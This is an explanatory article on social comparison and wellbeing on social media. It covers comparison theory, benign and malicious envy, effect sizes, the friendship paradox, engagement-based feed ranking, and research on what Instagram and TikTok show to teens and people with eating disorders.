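# Social media comparison, curated feeds and user wellbeing

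## Social comparison, curated feeds and how wellbeing is measured

Social comparison is judging oneself against other people, whether in looks, success, popularity or life as a whole. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. Social media gives people many more others to compare themselves with, since a user of Instagram or Facebook can look in on dozens of lives in a few minutes. Users see these lives through a curated feed, in which people choose what to post and a ranking algorithm then orders the posts for each user. Researchers disagree about how much this lowers wellbeing, and about how much of any harm comes from comparison.

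A woman in her twenties who recently joined a gym opens Instagram and sees a photo of a fitness influencer. She looks at it for about ten seconds, scrolls through a few more pictures on the influencer's profile and puts the phone down feeling worse about her own body. The influencer is her comparison target. The comparison is upward because the influencer seems fitter than she is; with someone who seemed less fit, it would be downward. *Country Differences in Social Comparison on Social Media* (Cheng, Burke and de Gant, 2020), a study conducted inside Facebook, adds lateral comparison, which is with someone at about one's own level.

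*Agency and Communion in Social Comparison* (2020) defines a comparison as a judgement of where some attribute of the self stands relative to the same attribute in another person or group. A user who sees a photograph therefore makes a comparison only if she relates it to something she knows about herself, whether deliberately or without noticing. This matters for research because a platform's logs record which posts she saw but contain no direct evidence of whether she compared herself with them.

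### Why people compare, and with whom

The theory behind most of this work comes from *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), by the American psychologist Leon Festinger. He argued that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, because someone who misjudges what he can do may be harmed or even killed. People prefer an objective test where one exists, and otherwise turn to other people. Even when a runner can time himself, he needs other runners' times to know whether his own is good. A poet depends largely on what others think of the poems. The woman at the gym is closer to the poet, because although she can count the kilograms she lifts, no instrument can measure whether she looks fit enough.

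Festinger also held that people prefer to compare themselves with similar others. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) explains that comparison with a similar person gives more precise and stable information than comparison with a very different one. Noba's *Social Comparison*, an introductory teaching text, gives the example of a casual tennis player who compares her game with that of other casual players rather than professionals. The text also treats relevance as a precondition for comparison. Someone who does not care about fitness will probably scroll past a fitness influencer and feel nothing.

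Under the original theory, a professional influencer should be a poor comparison target for a beginner. A revision from the 1970s helps explain why a beginner might still choose one. In the revised version, people sometimes look for similarity in attributes related to what they are judging, such as age or amount of practice, rather than in level of performance. An influencer of the beginner's own age and sex who posts about having started from nothing two years ago could be similar in this sense while looking far better than the beginner does.

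People also tend to compare themselves with those who are better off. Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), in *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on*, combined the results of studies from more than six decades. When participants could choose between a better-off and a worse-off target, and nothing had threatened their view of themselves, they strongly preferred the better-off one. Gerber and colleagues found no evidence that people under threat mainly chose worse-off targets, as some older theories held they would for comfort, although preferences became harder to tell apart when experimenters also offered a target at about the participant's own level.

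### Contrast, assimilation and envy

The woman felt further from the influencer after looking than before. Psychologists call this contrast, meaning that a person's view of themselves moves away from whoever they compare themselves with. If the comparison had instead led to assimilation, where that view moves toward the other person, she might have put the phone down thinking she was on her way to looking like the influencer.

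The psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model is one account of why a comparison leads to assimilation or contrast. The viewer first forms a quick hunch about whether she is like the target, then searches her memory for relevant facts about herself. If she thinks they are alike and recalls that she too trains three times a week and has begun to see results, her self-evaluation rises toward the target (assimilation). If she thinks they are different and recalls the workouts she skipped, it falls (contrast). The same photograph can in principle produce either response, but Gerber and colleagues found that contrast was by far the dominant one. Even when experimenters prompted people to think about similarities, assimilation was very weak.

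Upward comparison can also bring envy, the pain of seeing another person have what one lacks. (Jealousy, strictly speaking, is the fear of losing something one has to someone else.) Dutch has two words for envy, *benijden* and *afgunst*, and van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters used them to separate two emotions in *Leveling Up and Down* (2009). They first gave 48 people a story about a footballer who wins a place in a professional team while two teammates envy him, one in each sense. When asked which teammate would be more likely to commit a mean foul against the star if they met on the pitch, 41 picked the one who felt *afgunst*, and when asked who would start training more, 42 picked the one who felt *benijden*. The paper calls *afgunst* malicious envy, which aims at pulling the other person down, and *benijden* benign envy, which aims at moving oneself up.

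In their main Dutch study, 160 students each recalled a strong experience of benign envy, malicious envy, admiration or resentment and rated it on nine-point scales. Hoping that the other person would fail averaged 6.0 in malicious envy and 3.9 in benign envy, while wanting to improve one's own position averaged 5.0 in malicious envy and 6.6 in benign envy. Benign envy was still unpleasant, with frustration averaging 6.5, compared with 7.8 in malicious envy and 1.7 in admiration. A post can therefore motivate someone and make her feel bad at the same time, and a study that records only one of these effects will miss the other. The ratings rely on memory and on words that may carry their own stereotypes, but the same two patterns appeared in samples from the United States and Spain, where a single word covers both kinds of envy.

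The kind of envy people feel depends on how they interpret another person's advantage. In a further experiment, reported in *Appraisal patterns of envy and related emotions*, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters varied whether the advantage seemed deserved and how much control people seemed to have over their own situation. Both affected the type of envy but not its intensity, and an advantage that seemed undeserved produced more malicious envy. A woman is more likely to feel benign envy of an influencer's body if she believes it comes from years of training than if she attributes it to surgery and photo editing.

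### The feed and what a platform records

When Instagram launched in 2010, it showed each user a single stream of photos in chronological order. As people posted more than anyone could see, the company introduced a feed that ranks posts by what each user is likely to care about, according to the *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* (2022) from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook.

Social media feeds now mix posts from friends and other connections with posts that software recommends, which may come from accounts the user has no connection to. The balance has shifted a long way toward recommendations. In November 2025 the American judge James Boasberg rejected a claim by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, that Meta held an illegal monopoly. In his ruling, excerpted in Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout with FTC Over Instagram WhatsApp Deals*, he wrote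 that users a decade earlier saw updates from friends and are now more likely to scroll through content that AI recommends. Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* reports trial evidence that, in January 2025, users spent 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends.

Curated feeds change whom people compare themselves with. The "similar others" in Festinger's theory were mostly people one knew. An Instagram user now spends most of her time on the app looking at people who are not her friends, some of whom appear because software predicted that she would look at them. Influencers she follows fall between friends and recommended strangers, because she doesn't know them but chose to follow them.

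The predictions are based on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour toward posts. Instagram describes roughly a dozen predictions for each post and names five that weigh most in the feed: how likely the user is to spend a few seconds on the post, comment on it, like it, share it, or tap on the profile photo. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* also lists a prediction of whether the user will spend more than ten seconds on the first post in the feed. The woman in the example neither liked the photograph nor commented on it, but she looked at it for a long time and visited the profile, and both count as interest. How she felt was not recorded. This record is evidence of her revealed preference (what her behaviour suggests she wants), which may differ from her reflective preference (what she would say she wants after thinking about it).

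### What studies measure

When a social media user feels worse, a researcher has to decide in what respect. Momentary mood, or how good or bad a person feels right now, changes fastest and can shift from one post to the next. Life satisfaction is a judgement of one's life as a whole and usually changes more slowly. Psychologists often combine the two as subjective wellbeing, which consists of life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings.

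Self-esteem is how much people value themselves. Researchers measure it as a trait (a person's usual level) or a state (their level at that moment), and a short experiment can realistically change only the state. Body satisfaction is narrower and concerns how people see their own appearance. Symptoms of depression and anxiety are more serious. Researchers measure them with questionnaires about problems such as low mood, poor sleep and persistent worry. A higher score means more symptoms, but it is not a diagnosis.

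Results for one outcome do not carry over to another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison*, which pooled 48 articles reporting experiments, describes an experiment in which young women looked at "body-positive" posts showing a wider range of body types. Their mood and body satisfaction improved, but they also became more inclined to view themselves as objects to be looked at.

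### Reading an effect size

Studies use different questionnaires with different scales, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's scores normally spread around the average. An effect in SD units, which papers often label d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by that spread:

effect = (average of group A − average of group B) / SD

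Suppose an experiment pays half of its participants to leave a platform, and at the end the leavers score 0.06 SD higher on life satisfaction than those who stayed. If scores on a ten-point scale have an SD of 2 points, the difference is 0.12 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves the median person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A randomly chosen leaver would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen stayer a little under 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

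The experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* produced larger effects. Seeing upward targets lowered body image by 0.31 SD, which takes the median person to about the 38th percentile, and subjective wellbeing by 0.19 SD, to about the 42nd. However, the comparison groups included people who had looked at worse-off targets and may have felt better as a result, which could account for part of the difference.

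Very different effects on individuals can also produce the same average. Average wellbeing would drop by 0.06 SD if everyone became very slightly less happy. It would also drop by that much if one person in ten dropped by 0.6 SD, enough to take a median person to about the 27th percentile, and the other nine felt no change. Anyone deciding whether a feed needs fixing would want to know which of these had happened, and they can't learn that from the average alone.

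Surveys report a similar-looking number, but it describes differences between people. When Cheng and colleagues relate Facebook activity to comparison, a coefficient of −0.3 means that people one SD higher on the activity compare themselves 0.3 SD less often. It does not show what would happen if someone changed their habits.

### Why correlation leaves the direction open

Many surveys find that people who use social media more intensively report more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Feeds may lower people's mood, people who already feel low may stay in and scroll, or some other circumstance may cause both. Losing a job, for example, can give someone more time for their phone and more reason to be unhappy. All three explanations would produce the same correlation, but they call for different remedies.

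Studies disagree about whether social comparison lowers wellbeing or low wellbeing leads to comparison. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which comparison on Facebook led to depression, and other research in which depression led to more frequent comparison and not the reverse. Meier and Johnson (2022) reviewed the field in *Social comparison and envy on social media* and found that earlier work linked comparison and envy to lower wellbeing, while newer studies increasingly report positive links, reverse or two-way effects, and effects that differ from person to person. Studies that follow the same people over months help show which change came first, though a third factor may still cause both.

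Questionnaires can also mix social comparison with the feelings that follow it. Cheng and colleagues used four questions to measure how often people compare themselves with others, one of which asks how often they feel worse about themselves after comparing. They meant this question to capture a consequence of comparison, but its answers correlated so closely with those to the other three that they kept all four as a single scale. The choice is statistically defensible, but it means that a high score partly records feeling bad and will tend to go with low wellbeing for that reason alone.

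Random assignment deals with most of this. In 2014 the psychologist Erin Vogel and colleagues found that frequent Facebook users had lower trait self-esteem, a result open to every reading above. They then ran an experiment in which some participants saw an invented profile of an attractive, fit and healthy person, and others saw one of someone worse off. Those who saw the attractive person's profile reported lower self-esteem afterwards. Because the profiles were assigned at random, participants' earlier self-esteem cannot explain the difference. The experiment establishes only that state self-esteem changed after a brief look at a stranger's page, not what effect years of use would have.

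Personalised feeds make the correlational evidence even harder to interpret. A woman who is already unhappy with her body may linger on pictures of fit strangers, and the software may then show her more of them. In a survey, women with such feeds would report being less satisfied with their bodies, even if the pictures had not affected their satisfaction.

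## Why posts show better lives than people lead

Even if Instagram showed all posts in chronological order instead of ranking them, the people in a feed would probably seem better off than the average user. This is because people are more willing to post about good moments than bad ones, and the people whose posts a user sees are not a random sample.

### Selective posting

A woman might post a photo on the day she first lifts her own body weight and nothing on the days she skips training. Burke, Cheng and de Gant (2020) note in *Social Comparison and Facebook*, a paper built around an 18-country survey, that people are reluctant to share bad news both online and offline. Social media also gives people more control over how they appear, since they can choose what to post and remove unflattering material others have posted about them.

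Burke and colleagues cite an analysis of Facebook posts to which users had attached a feeling, such as "feeling blessed" or "feeling lonely". Of these, 57% were positive and 43% negative, a smaller imbalance than the phrase "highlight reel" suggests. But these figures cover only posts with a feeling attached, and a beach photo can look enviable without one. They also don't measure how selective people were, which would require comparing their posts with the rest of their lives.

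Jordan and colleagues (2011) provide better evidence on that comparison in *Misery has more company than people think*. They asked people about their emotional experiences and how visible these had been to others. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the college students they surveyed were nearly twice as likely to have negative emotions in private as positive ones, and three times as likely to hide them deliberately. Participants underestimated how many of their peers had common negative experiences, but not how many had positive ones. Participants in a further study made similar errors about people they knew well, partly because those people suppressed their negative emotions more than their positive ones.

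People underestimate how common other people's troubles are, but they seem to overestimate how strong an emotion is once they can see it. In seven studies with 2,866 participants, Genzer et al. (2025) found that people tended to rate others' emotions as more intense than those others did themselves, especially when the emotions were negative. This happened in text, on video and in live conversation, and with romantic partners as well as strangers. *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), a preregistered replication of part of the work by Jordan and colleagues, distinguishes in its title between underestimating how common emotions are and overestimating how intense they are. A woman who sees a friend crying may therefore think the friend is more upset than the friend really is. Her picture of her friends' lives is too rosy mainly because she rarely sees them cry, and a feed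 of chosen moments means she sees it even less often.

People also tend to think that others lead richer and more active social lives than they do, although they usually see themselves in a flattering light. In *Home alone*, Deri, Davidai and Gilovich (2017) found this belief in most participants across 11 studies of 3,293 people, including students, mall shoppers and members of an online panel with a range of incomes. It was especially strong for things like how many parties one attends. The researchers explain that trendsetters and socialites come to mind most easily as a standard of comparison. When the researchers made such people come to mind less easily, the bias disappeared.

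People can overestimate how much others socialize even without social media, but social media probably makes very sociable people easier to remember. A party can produce dozens of photos, while an evening alone on the sofa usually produces none.

### The friendship paradox

People can also be right that their friends are more sociable than they are. In 1991 the sociologist Scott Feld showed that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This happens because someone with 1,000 friends appears in 1,000 people's lists of friends, while someone with 10 appears in only 10. Researchers now call this the friendship paradox, and *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) reviews three decades of work on it.

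To see how large the effect is, let k be a person's number of friends, μ the mean of k across the network and σ² its variance. Now join all the lists of friends into one long list and write beside each name how many friends that person has. Someone with k friends appears k times, each time with the number k, and so adds k² to the total. With N people in the network, the list has Nμ entries. The numbers on it add up to N times the mean of k², which equals N(μ² + σ²). Dividing the total by the number of entries gives the average over friendships:

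average number of friends a friend has = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ²/μ

The second term is zero only if everyone has the same number of friends. Otherwise, it grows with the inequality between them.

Suppose that in every 1,000 users of a large network, 900 have 100 friends each and 100 have 1,000 friends each. The mean number of friends is 190 and the variance is 72,900. If all the users' friend lists are combined, the average friend count across the entries is 190 + 72,900/190, or about 574. The popular users are a tenth of the population but fill 100,000 of the 190,000 places on the combined list, which is more than half. Nine in ten users have fewer friends than the mean of 190, regardless of who is friends with whom.

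The real Facebook network was similar. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) analysed all 721 million active users and found a mean of 190 friends and a median of only 99. Lee and Jo report that the person at the other end of a friendship had about 635 friends on average. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), a majority of first-year college students believe their peers are better connected than they are. In a network as unequal as Facebook's, a majority would in fact have fewer friends than the average member.

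The average over friendships alone does not show what a typical user sees. If the users in the example with 100 friends befriended only each other, and those with 1,000 did the same, the average would still be 574, but every user would have exactly as many friends as each of her friends had. On Facebook, about 93% of users had fewer friends than their own friends had on average. One extremely popular friend can raise that average, so the median is a better measure, and 84% of users also had fewer friends than the median among their friends. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) calls this second pattern, in which most of a person's friends have more friends than that person does, the "strong friendship paradox".

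Following can be more lopsided than friendship, because an influencer doesn't have to follow anyone back. Lee and Jo describe data on 28.5 million Twitter users in which randomly chosen users had an average of 42 followers, while the accounts they followed had about 1,600.

### From popularity to happiness

A user whose friends are popular does not necessarily see friends who are happier, richer or better looking. For any such trait x, one can write each person's x beside every appearance of their name on the combined list and take the average again:

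average of x among friends = average of x in the population + cov(k, x) / μ

The covariance, cov(k, x), is positive if people with more friends tend to have more of the trait. Suppose the popular users in the example rate their happiness at 6 out of 10 and everyone else rates theirs at 5. The population average is 5.1, but the average among friends is about 5.5 because the popular users fill more than half of the places on the list. If the popular users rated theirs at 4 instead, the population average would be 4.9 and the average among friends about 4.5, so friends would look less happy than people in general. *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation* (Jo and Eom, 2014) describes this reversal.

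The friendship paradox therefore gives no general reason to expect friends to be better off in every way. In *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes*, Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2024) found that the generalised paradox failed about half the time when they assigned traits to people at random. In *Node-based Generalized Friendship Paradox fails* (2021), they showed that it can fail even for a trait positively correlated with popularity, if one averages first over each person's friends and then over people. For example, a popular person's happiness might be visible mostly to other popular people, each of whom has hundreds of other friends, so it has little effect on the average happiness of their friends.

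People with more friends almost automatically get more likes, because more people might like their posts. Scissors, Burke and Wengrovitz (2016), in *What's in a Like?*, combined a survey of 2,109 Facebook users with records of the likes and comments received by their 970,135 friends. They found what they call a "like paradox", in which a user's friends receive more likes than the user does. A user who compares her like counts with her friends' may conclude that people find her less interesting, when her friends simply have larger audiences.

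Most people surveyed did not feel strongly that getting "enough" likes was important, and about two-thirds of regular posters got more than enough by their own standard. They cared more about who liked a post than how many people did. Those with lower self-esteem were more likely to think likes were important and to feel bad when they got too few, so the like paradox may matter a lot to some users but very little to most.

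The effect is much weaker for happiness than for popularity. In *The happiness paradox*, Bollen, Gonçalves and colleagues (2016) studied 39,110 Twitter users. They counted users who followed each other as friends, and measured happiness with software that scored how positive each user's tweets were. About 94% of users were less popular than their friends on average, but only 59% were less happy. When the researchers reassigned the happiness scores at random, the share who were less happy fell to 50%. The correlation between happiness and popularity was only about 0.1.

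A correlation that small makes a user's friends only slightly happier than average. On Facebook in 2011, users had an average of 190 friends, and their friends had an average of 635, which implies that the SD of the number of friends was about one and a half times the mean. If happiness and number of friends had a correlation of 0.1 there too, a friend would on average be about 0.15 SD happier than the average user, or at roughly the 56th percentile. The difference is probably larger for traits that attract followers. Many people follow a fitness influencer because she looks fit, so follower counts should correlate more strongly with fitness than popularity does with happiness.

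*Sentiment Paradoxes in Social Networks* (Zhou, Jin and Zafarani, 2020) found a similar pattern on the blogging site LiveJournal, where users could label a post with one of 132 moods. About 55% of users were less positive than their friends on average, compared with 50% when the researchers shuffled the scores. Users' moods had little to do with how active they were here, so frequent posters probably added little to this difference, even though they take up more of an unranked feed.

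Popularity does not explain all of the Twitter result. Among users in an unhappy cluster, whose friends also tended to be unhappy, 67% were less happy than their friends were on average, even though happiness and popularity were slightly negatively correlated in that group. Bollen and colleagues suggest that moods may spread between friends or that friends commiserate.

Both studies also measured happiness from posts. Popular users may really be happier, or they may just write more cheerfully because they have a bigger audience. In the second case, the two filters would be hard to separate, because part of the apparent difference between people would be a difference in what they choose to post.

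### Do viewers correct for this?

None of this shows that users hold false beliefs. A woman who notices that her friends have more friends than she does is usually right. She makes a mistake only if she treats them as typical and concludes that she is less popular than most people. She could avoid that mistake if she understood that people with many friends are overrepresented among anyone's friends. Disclaimers on unrealistic posts are meant to help in a similar way.

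*The Friendship Paradox* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people make this correction in a laboratory game. The 320 participants played in networks of 20, where each had between one and four connections and could see the whole network. In each round, they chose a number between 0 and 30, and earned most by choosing the midpoint between the average choice of all the other players and a personal reference value. That value was 0 for someone with one connection and rose by 10 with each further connection. Well-connected players therefore had reason to choose higher numbers, and they also appeared more often among other players' neighbours.

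One group saw the previous choices of everyone in the network, while the other saw only those of their neighbours. Suppose a player with two connections, whose reference value is 10, sees that her neighbours chose 16 on average when the whole network averaged 12. Her best choice is 11, but if she assumes her neighbours are typical, she will choose 13 and earn less. Participants who saw only their neighbours made roughly this error. They chose higher numbers on average than the fully informed group at every number of connections and in both networks, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

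The participants had 30 rounds to learn. After ten rounds, the experimenters moved half of them to new positions, which also gave those who stayed new neighbours, and after another ten they moved people back. Any correction was negligible and temporary. Social media users have far less information about their network than these participants did, although choosing numbers for money differs considerably from judging how one's life is going.

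The evidence on selective posting supports the same conclusion, but less directly. People told Jordan and colleagues that they hide their own bad moments, so they could infer that others do too. Their estimates suggest that they don't allow for this enough, even with people they know well. In *Overestimation of Emotions in Texts*, participants who read responses to news articles under controlled conditions overestimated the emotion in them. Viewers who discounted posts as exaggerated should have underestimated it.

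*Why We Don't Click* (Ellison et al., 2020) cites research in which people who spent more time on Facebook were more likely to believe that others were happier and had better lives. Jordan and colleagues found that people who gave lower estimates of others' negative experiences were lonelier and less satisfied with life. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show which came first.

However, the friendship paradox does not seem to make most people want more friends. Lee and Jo describe a 2021 survey of about 85,500 Facebook users, 79% of whom had fewer friends than their friends did on average. Only 47% wanted more friends, and 9% wanted fewer. People with more friends were more likely to want more, even among those with over 3,500, who no longer had fewer friends than their friends did.

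## How ranking algorithms choose whom users compare themselves with

The posts available to a user show better lives than most people lead, because people post selectively and popular people appear on many lists of friends. But users see only some of these posts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Instagram's users saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. The order of the feed therefore largely determines whose lives a user sees and can compare with her own.

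### From available posts to a ranked feed

Large platforms rank posts in broadly similar ways. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, describes four stages. Software first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. The system then selects about 500 candidates that might interest the user from what may be millions of items. It scores each candidate by the user's predicted engagement and finally adjusts the order.

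The scores depend on predictions of what the user will do, such as liking a post or looking at it for a long time. The system bases these predictions on how similar users behaved toward similar posts. Two users are similar if they have engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts are similar if many of the same users have engaged with them. Platforms also use information such as a user's age, language and connections, but behaviour matters most once there is enough data on it. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

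The system can find patterns in these records without having names for them. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for the best algorithm to predict them. The top entries all used matrix factorisation, a method that explains ratings by giving each film a set of hidden attributes and each viewer a set of preferences for them. From the ratings alone, it could detect that certain films shared an attribute that certain viewers liked, but it couldn't label that attribute "comedy". Social media platforms have too many posts for this exact method, but many similarly represent users and posts as points in a space with hundreds of unnamed dimensions.

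A ranking algorithm could learn that some users look for a long time at photos with a quality that a person would call enviable, without anyone programming in an idea of envy or comparison. Platforms have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan, very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation goes into the algorithms.

The next step is to combine the predictions into one score. Brown gives a simplified formula, taken from work by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which Pr means "probability of":

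score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Suppose two posts could appear in the feed of the woman who recently joined a gym, a friend's photo of a birthday lunch and a fitness influencer's photo of her own stomach muscles. Neither post is fake, news or clickbait, so the last three terms of the formula are zero. The formula doesn't give a unit for viewing time, so this example uses tens of seconds.

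| Prediction | Friend's lunch | Influencer's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected viewing time (tens of seconds) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.35 | 3.38 |

The user is six times as likely to like her friend's lunch photo, but the influencer's photo scores more than twice as high because its predicted viewing time is eight seconds rather than two. Without the viewing-time term, the lunch photo would score higher, at 0.55 to 0.18. The formula has no term for comparison, so the score would be the same whether she was comparing her stomach with the influencer's or looking because she wanted to copy the exercise.

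Finally, Instagram adjusts the feed as a whole. One rule, quoted in Popular Science's *Meta's new 'system cards' make Instagram's AI algorithm a little less mysterious*, allows no more than three posts in a row from the same account. This limits how many posts a user sees in a row from one fit influencer, but the next post may come from another who is just as fit.

Other adjustments to the ranking algorithm can change whose posts a user sees. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", which gave extra weight to posts from people close to the user. Narayanan interprets this as a deliberate attempt to counter the algorithm's emphasis on engagement, since an algorithm that predicted engagement well would already account for how much users like posts from their friends.

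### How comparison targets reach the feed

Likes can help a post reach more people. According to Hypebeast's *Meta Explains How Its AI Decides Your Facebook and Instagram Algorithm*, the signals for Facebook's feed include how many of a user's friends have liked a post. If a friend's holiday photos get more likes than her photos of an ordinary Tuesday, the holiday photos will move up in other friends' feeds and may collect more likes there.

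The same process affects which of a person's posts become widely known. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a 2022 paper on TikTok, where the top 20% of an account's videos got 76% of its views. An account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. Most viewers therefore know a creator through a few very successful videos. These aren't necessarily the most enviable ones, since a video of someone dropping a barbell may do better than one of a perfect lift. But for creators who succeed by looking good, ranking further filters the posts they had already chosen to share.

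Matching users by behaviour affects how relevant a comparison target is. If the woman behaves like other women in their twenties who have just taken up weightlifting, she will tend to see whatever held their attention. The system can do this without asking anyone's age or sex. Some years ago, Black Netflix users complained that the service showed them thumbnails of minor Black characters, and the company replied that it did not ask about race. Narayanan points out that both could be true, because viewing histories partly reflect race. An influencer who reaches the woman's feed this way will probably share her interests and may be close to her in age, and these similarities can make a much fitter person seem a fair standard of comparison.

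Platforms also recommend accounts. Meta's documented ranking systems include "People You May Know" on Facebook and "Suggested Accounts" on Instagram. A recommendation can have a lasting effect because once a user follows an account, its later posts become candidates for her feed. If these systems favour people who already have many connections, they also strengthen the friendship paradox.

Users can influence the feed without meaning to, just by slowing down at a video, because the system learns from how long they look. In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain list signals that TikTok may use, including watch time, replays, pauses, profile visits and swipe speed. They therefore warn that users are unlikely to get rid of harmful videos simply by not liking them.

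Ranking algorithms also affect whom users compare themselves with as feeds shift from friends to recommended strangers. Instagram now uses one AI system to order posts from accounts a user follows and another to recommend posts from accounts she doesn't. The second system draws on a portion of Instagram's public content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI recommended more than 20% of the content in Facebook and Instagram feeds (Fortune, 2023). By November 2025 people mainly watched recommended short videos on both, according to SpaceDaily's report on the Meta monopoly ruling.

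Recommendations matter for comparison partly because they greatly enlarge the pool of people users can compare themselves with. A woman with 190 friends might know one or two people with an athlete's body, but Instagram has enough public accounts of such people to fill her feed every day.

### How much a weak preference can change a feed

Even a weak link between engagement and enviable posts can have a noticeable effect, because platforms show so few of the posts they could. Suppose someone rated every available post by how enviable it looked, and these ratings had a correlation of r with predicted engagement. If both follow a bell curve, then:

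average enviability of shown posts = r × i

If a platform shows a user the top tenth of available posts by predicted engagement, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations (SD) above the average available post, and the posts shown average 1.755 SD above it. With a correlation of 0.3 between predicted engagement and enviability, the average shown post is 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 SD, more enviable than the average available post, which puts it at about the 70th percentile for enviability.

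A correlation of 0.3 is fairly weak. Predicted engagement accounts for only 9% of the variation in how enviable posts look, so plenty of posts in the top tenth would show nothing that anyone would envy. The effect appears in the average over many posts. Narayanan similarly says of recommendation in general that users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them, so the predictions are poor guides to what one person will do with one post but accurate in the aggregate.

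A larger pool makes the selection stricter. If the user reads the same number of posts but the platform chooses them from ten times as many, she sees the top 1% instead of the top 10%. With the same correlation, the average post she sees is then about 0.80 SD more enviable than the average available post. If the pool grows tenfold again, the difference rises to about 1.01 SD.

The 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure will differ between users. For the woman at the gym, who stops at pictures of fit people, it might be 0.5, which would make the top tenth of her ranked posts 0.88 SD more enviable than the posts available to her. For someone who mostly watches plumbing videos, it could be negative, and ranking would then show him fewer enviable people than a random selection would. Ranking by engagement therefore pushes users toward upward comparison only if they give enviable posts more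 of their attention, and these users may well include the people who compare themselves most.

### What vulnerable users see

Researchers at Meta studied whether teenagers who feel bad about their bodies see different posts. During the 2023–24 academic year, they asked 1,149 teens how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually reviewed a sample of what those teens had seen over three months. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, 223 of them often felt this way. Body-focused and "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what these teens saw, compared with 3.3% of what the others saw. These posts prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating.

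The sample is large for a study in which people checked the posts by hand, and it consists of what teens saw rather than what they remembered seeing. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the research for Reuters, called the methods robust and thought the results supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teens and shows them harmful content.

Meta's researchers wrote that the study cannot establish whether the posts caused teens' dissatisfaction with their bodies. Teens who already disliked their bodies may have looked for such posts. The posts may also have caused the dissatisfaction, since the survey asked how teens felt after using Instagram, and those who saw more of these posts had more occasions to feel bad. Radesky noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from search, so deliberate searching is less likely to explain the whole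 difference. But the feed also depends on which accounts a teen follows and which posts she lingers on.

The dissatisfied teens also saw more posts in a wider set of sensitive categories, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, which together made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the others. Fight videos are not obvious material for upward comparison, so something broader, such as a general attraction to intense content, may explain part of the pattern.

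*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating what users asked for from what they received. The study analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. Participants donated their data, so the researchers could see both which videos appeared in each feed and which ones the user liked.

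The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146% more appearance-oriented videos, 335% more dieting videos and 142% more exercise videos than those of healthy people, according to results quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. They also contained 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which resemble pro-anorexia material, or about 44 times as many. A ratio this large can come from a very low starting point. If one in 10,000 videos in a healthy person's feed were toxic, the share in the feed of someone with an eating disorder would be about 0.44%.

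People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like dieting videos but much more likely to receive them, so likes could not account for the difference. In a later review, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain suggest that passive signals such as watch time were responsible. That explanation fits how the ranking works, but it is an inference. Users also follow accounts and search for topics, and they can seek out a video and watch it to the end without liking it.

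The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so heavier use does not explain the difference either. People with eating disorders also reported comparing their appearance with others on TikTok more often, by 0.86 SD, a large gap. This is consistent with a loop in which people compare themselves with others in videos, watch for longer and are then shown more videos that invite comparison. It doesn't show that the loop caused anyone's eating disorder, because the participants with eating disorders already had them when the study began.

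In *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024) found that people who engaged more with appearance-related videos were recommended more of them and reported more upward comparison and more eating disorder symptoms. Each step of the proposed loop was associated with the next, but the survey couldn't establish which came first.

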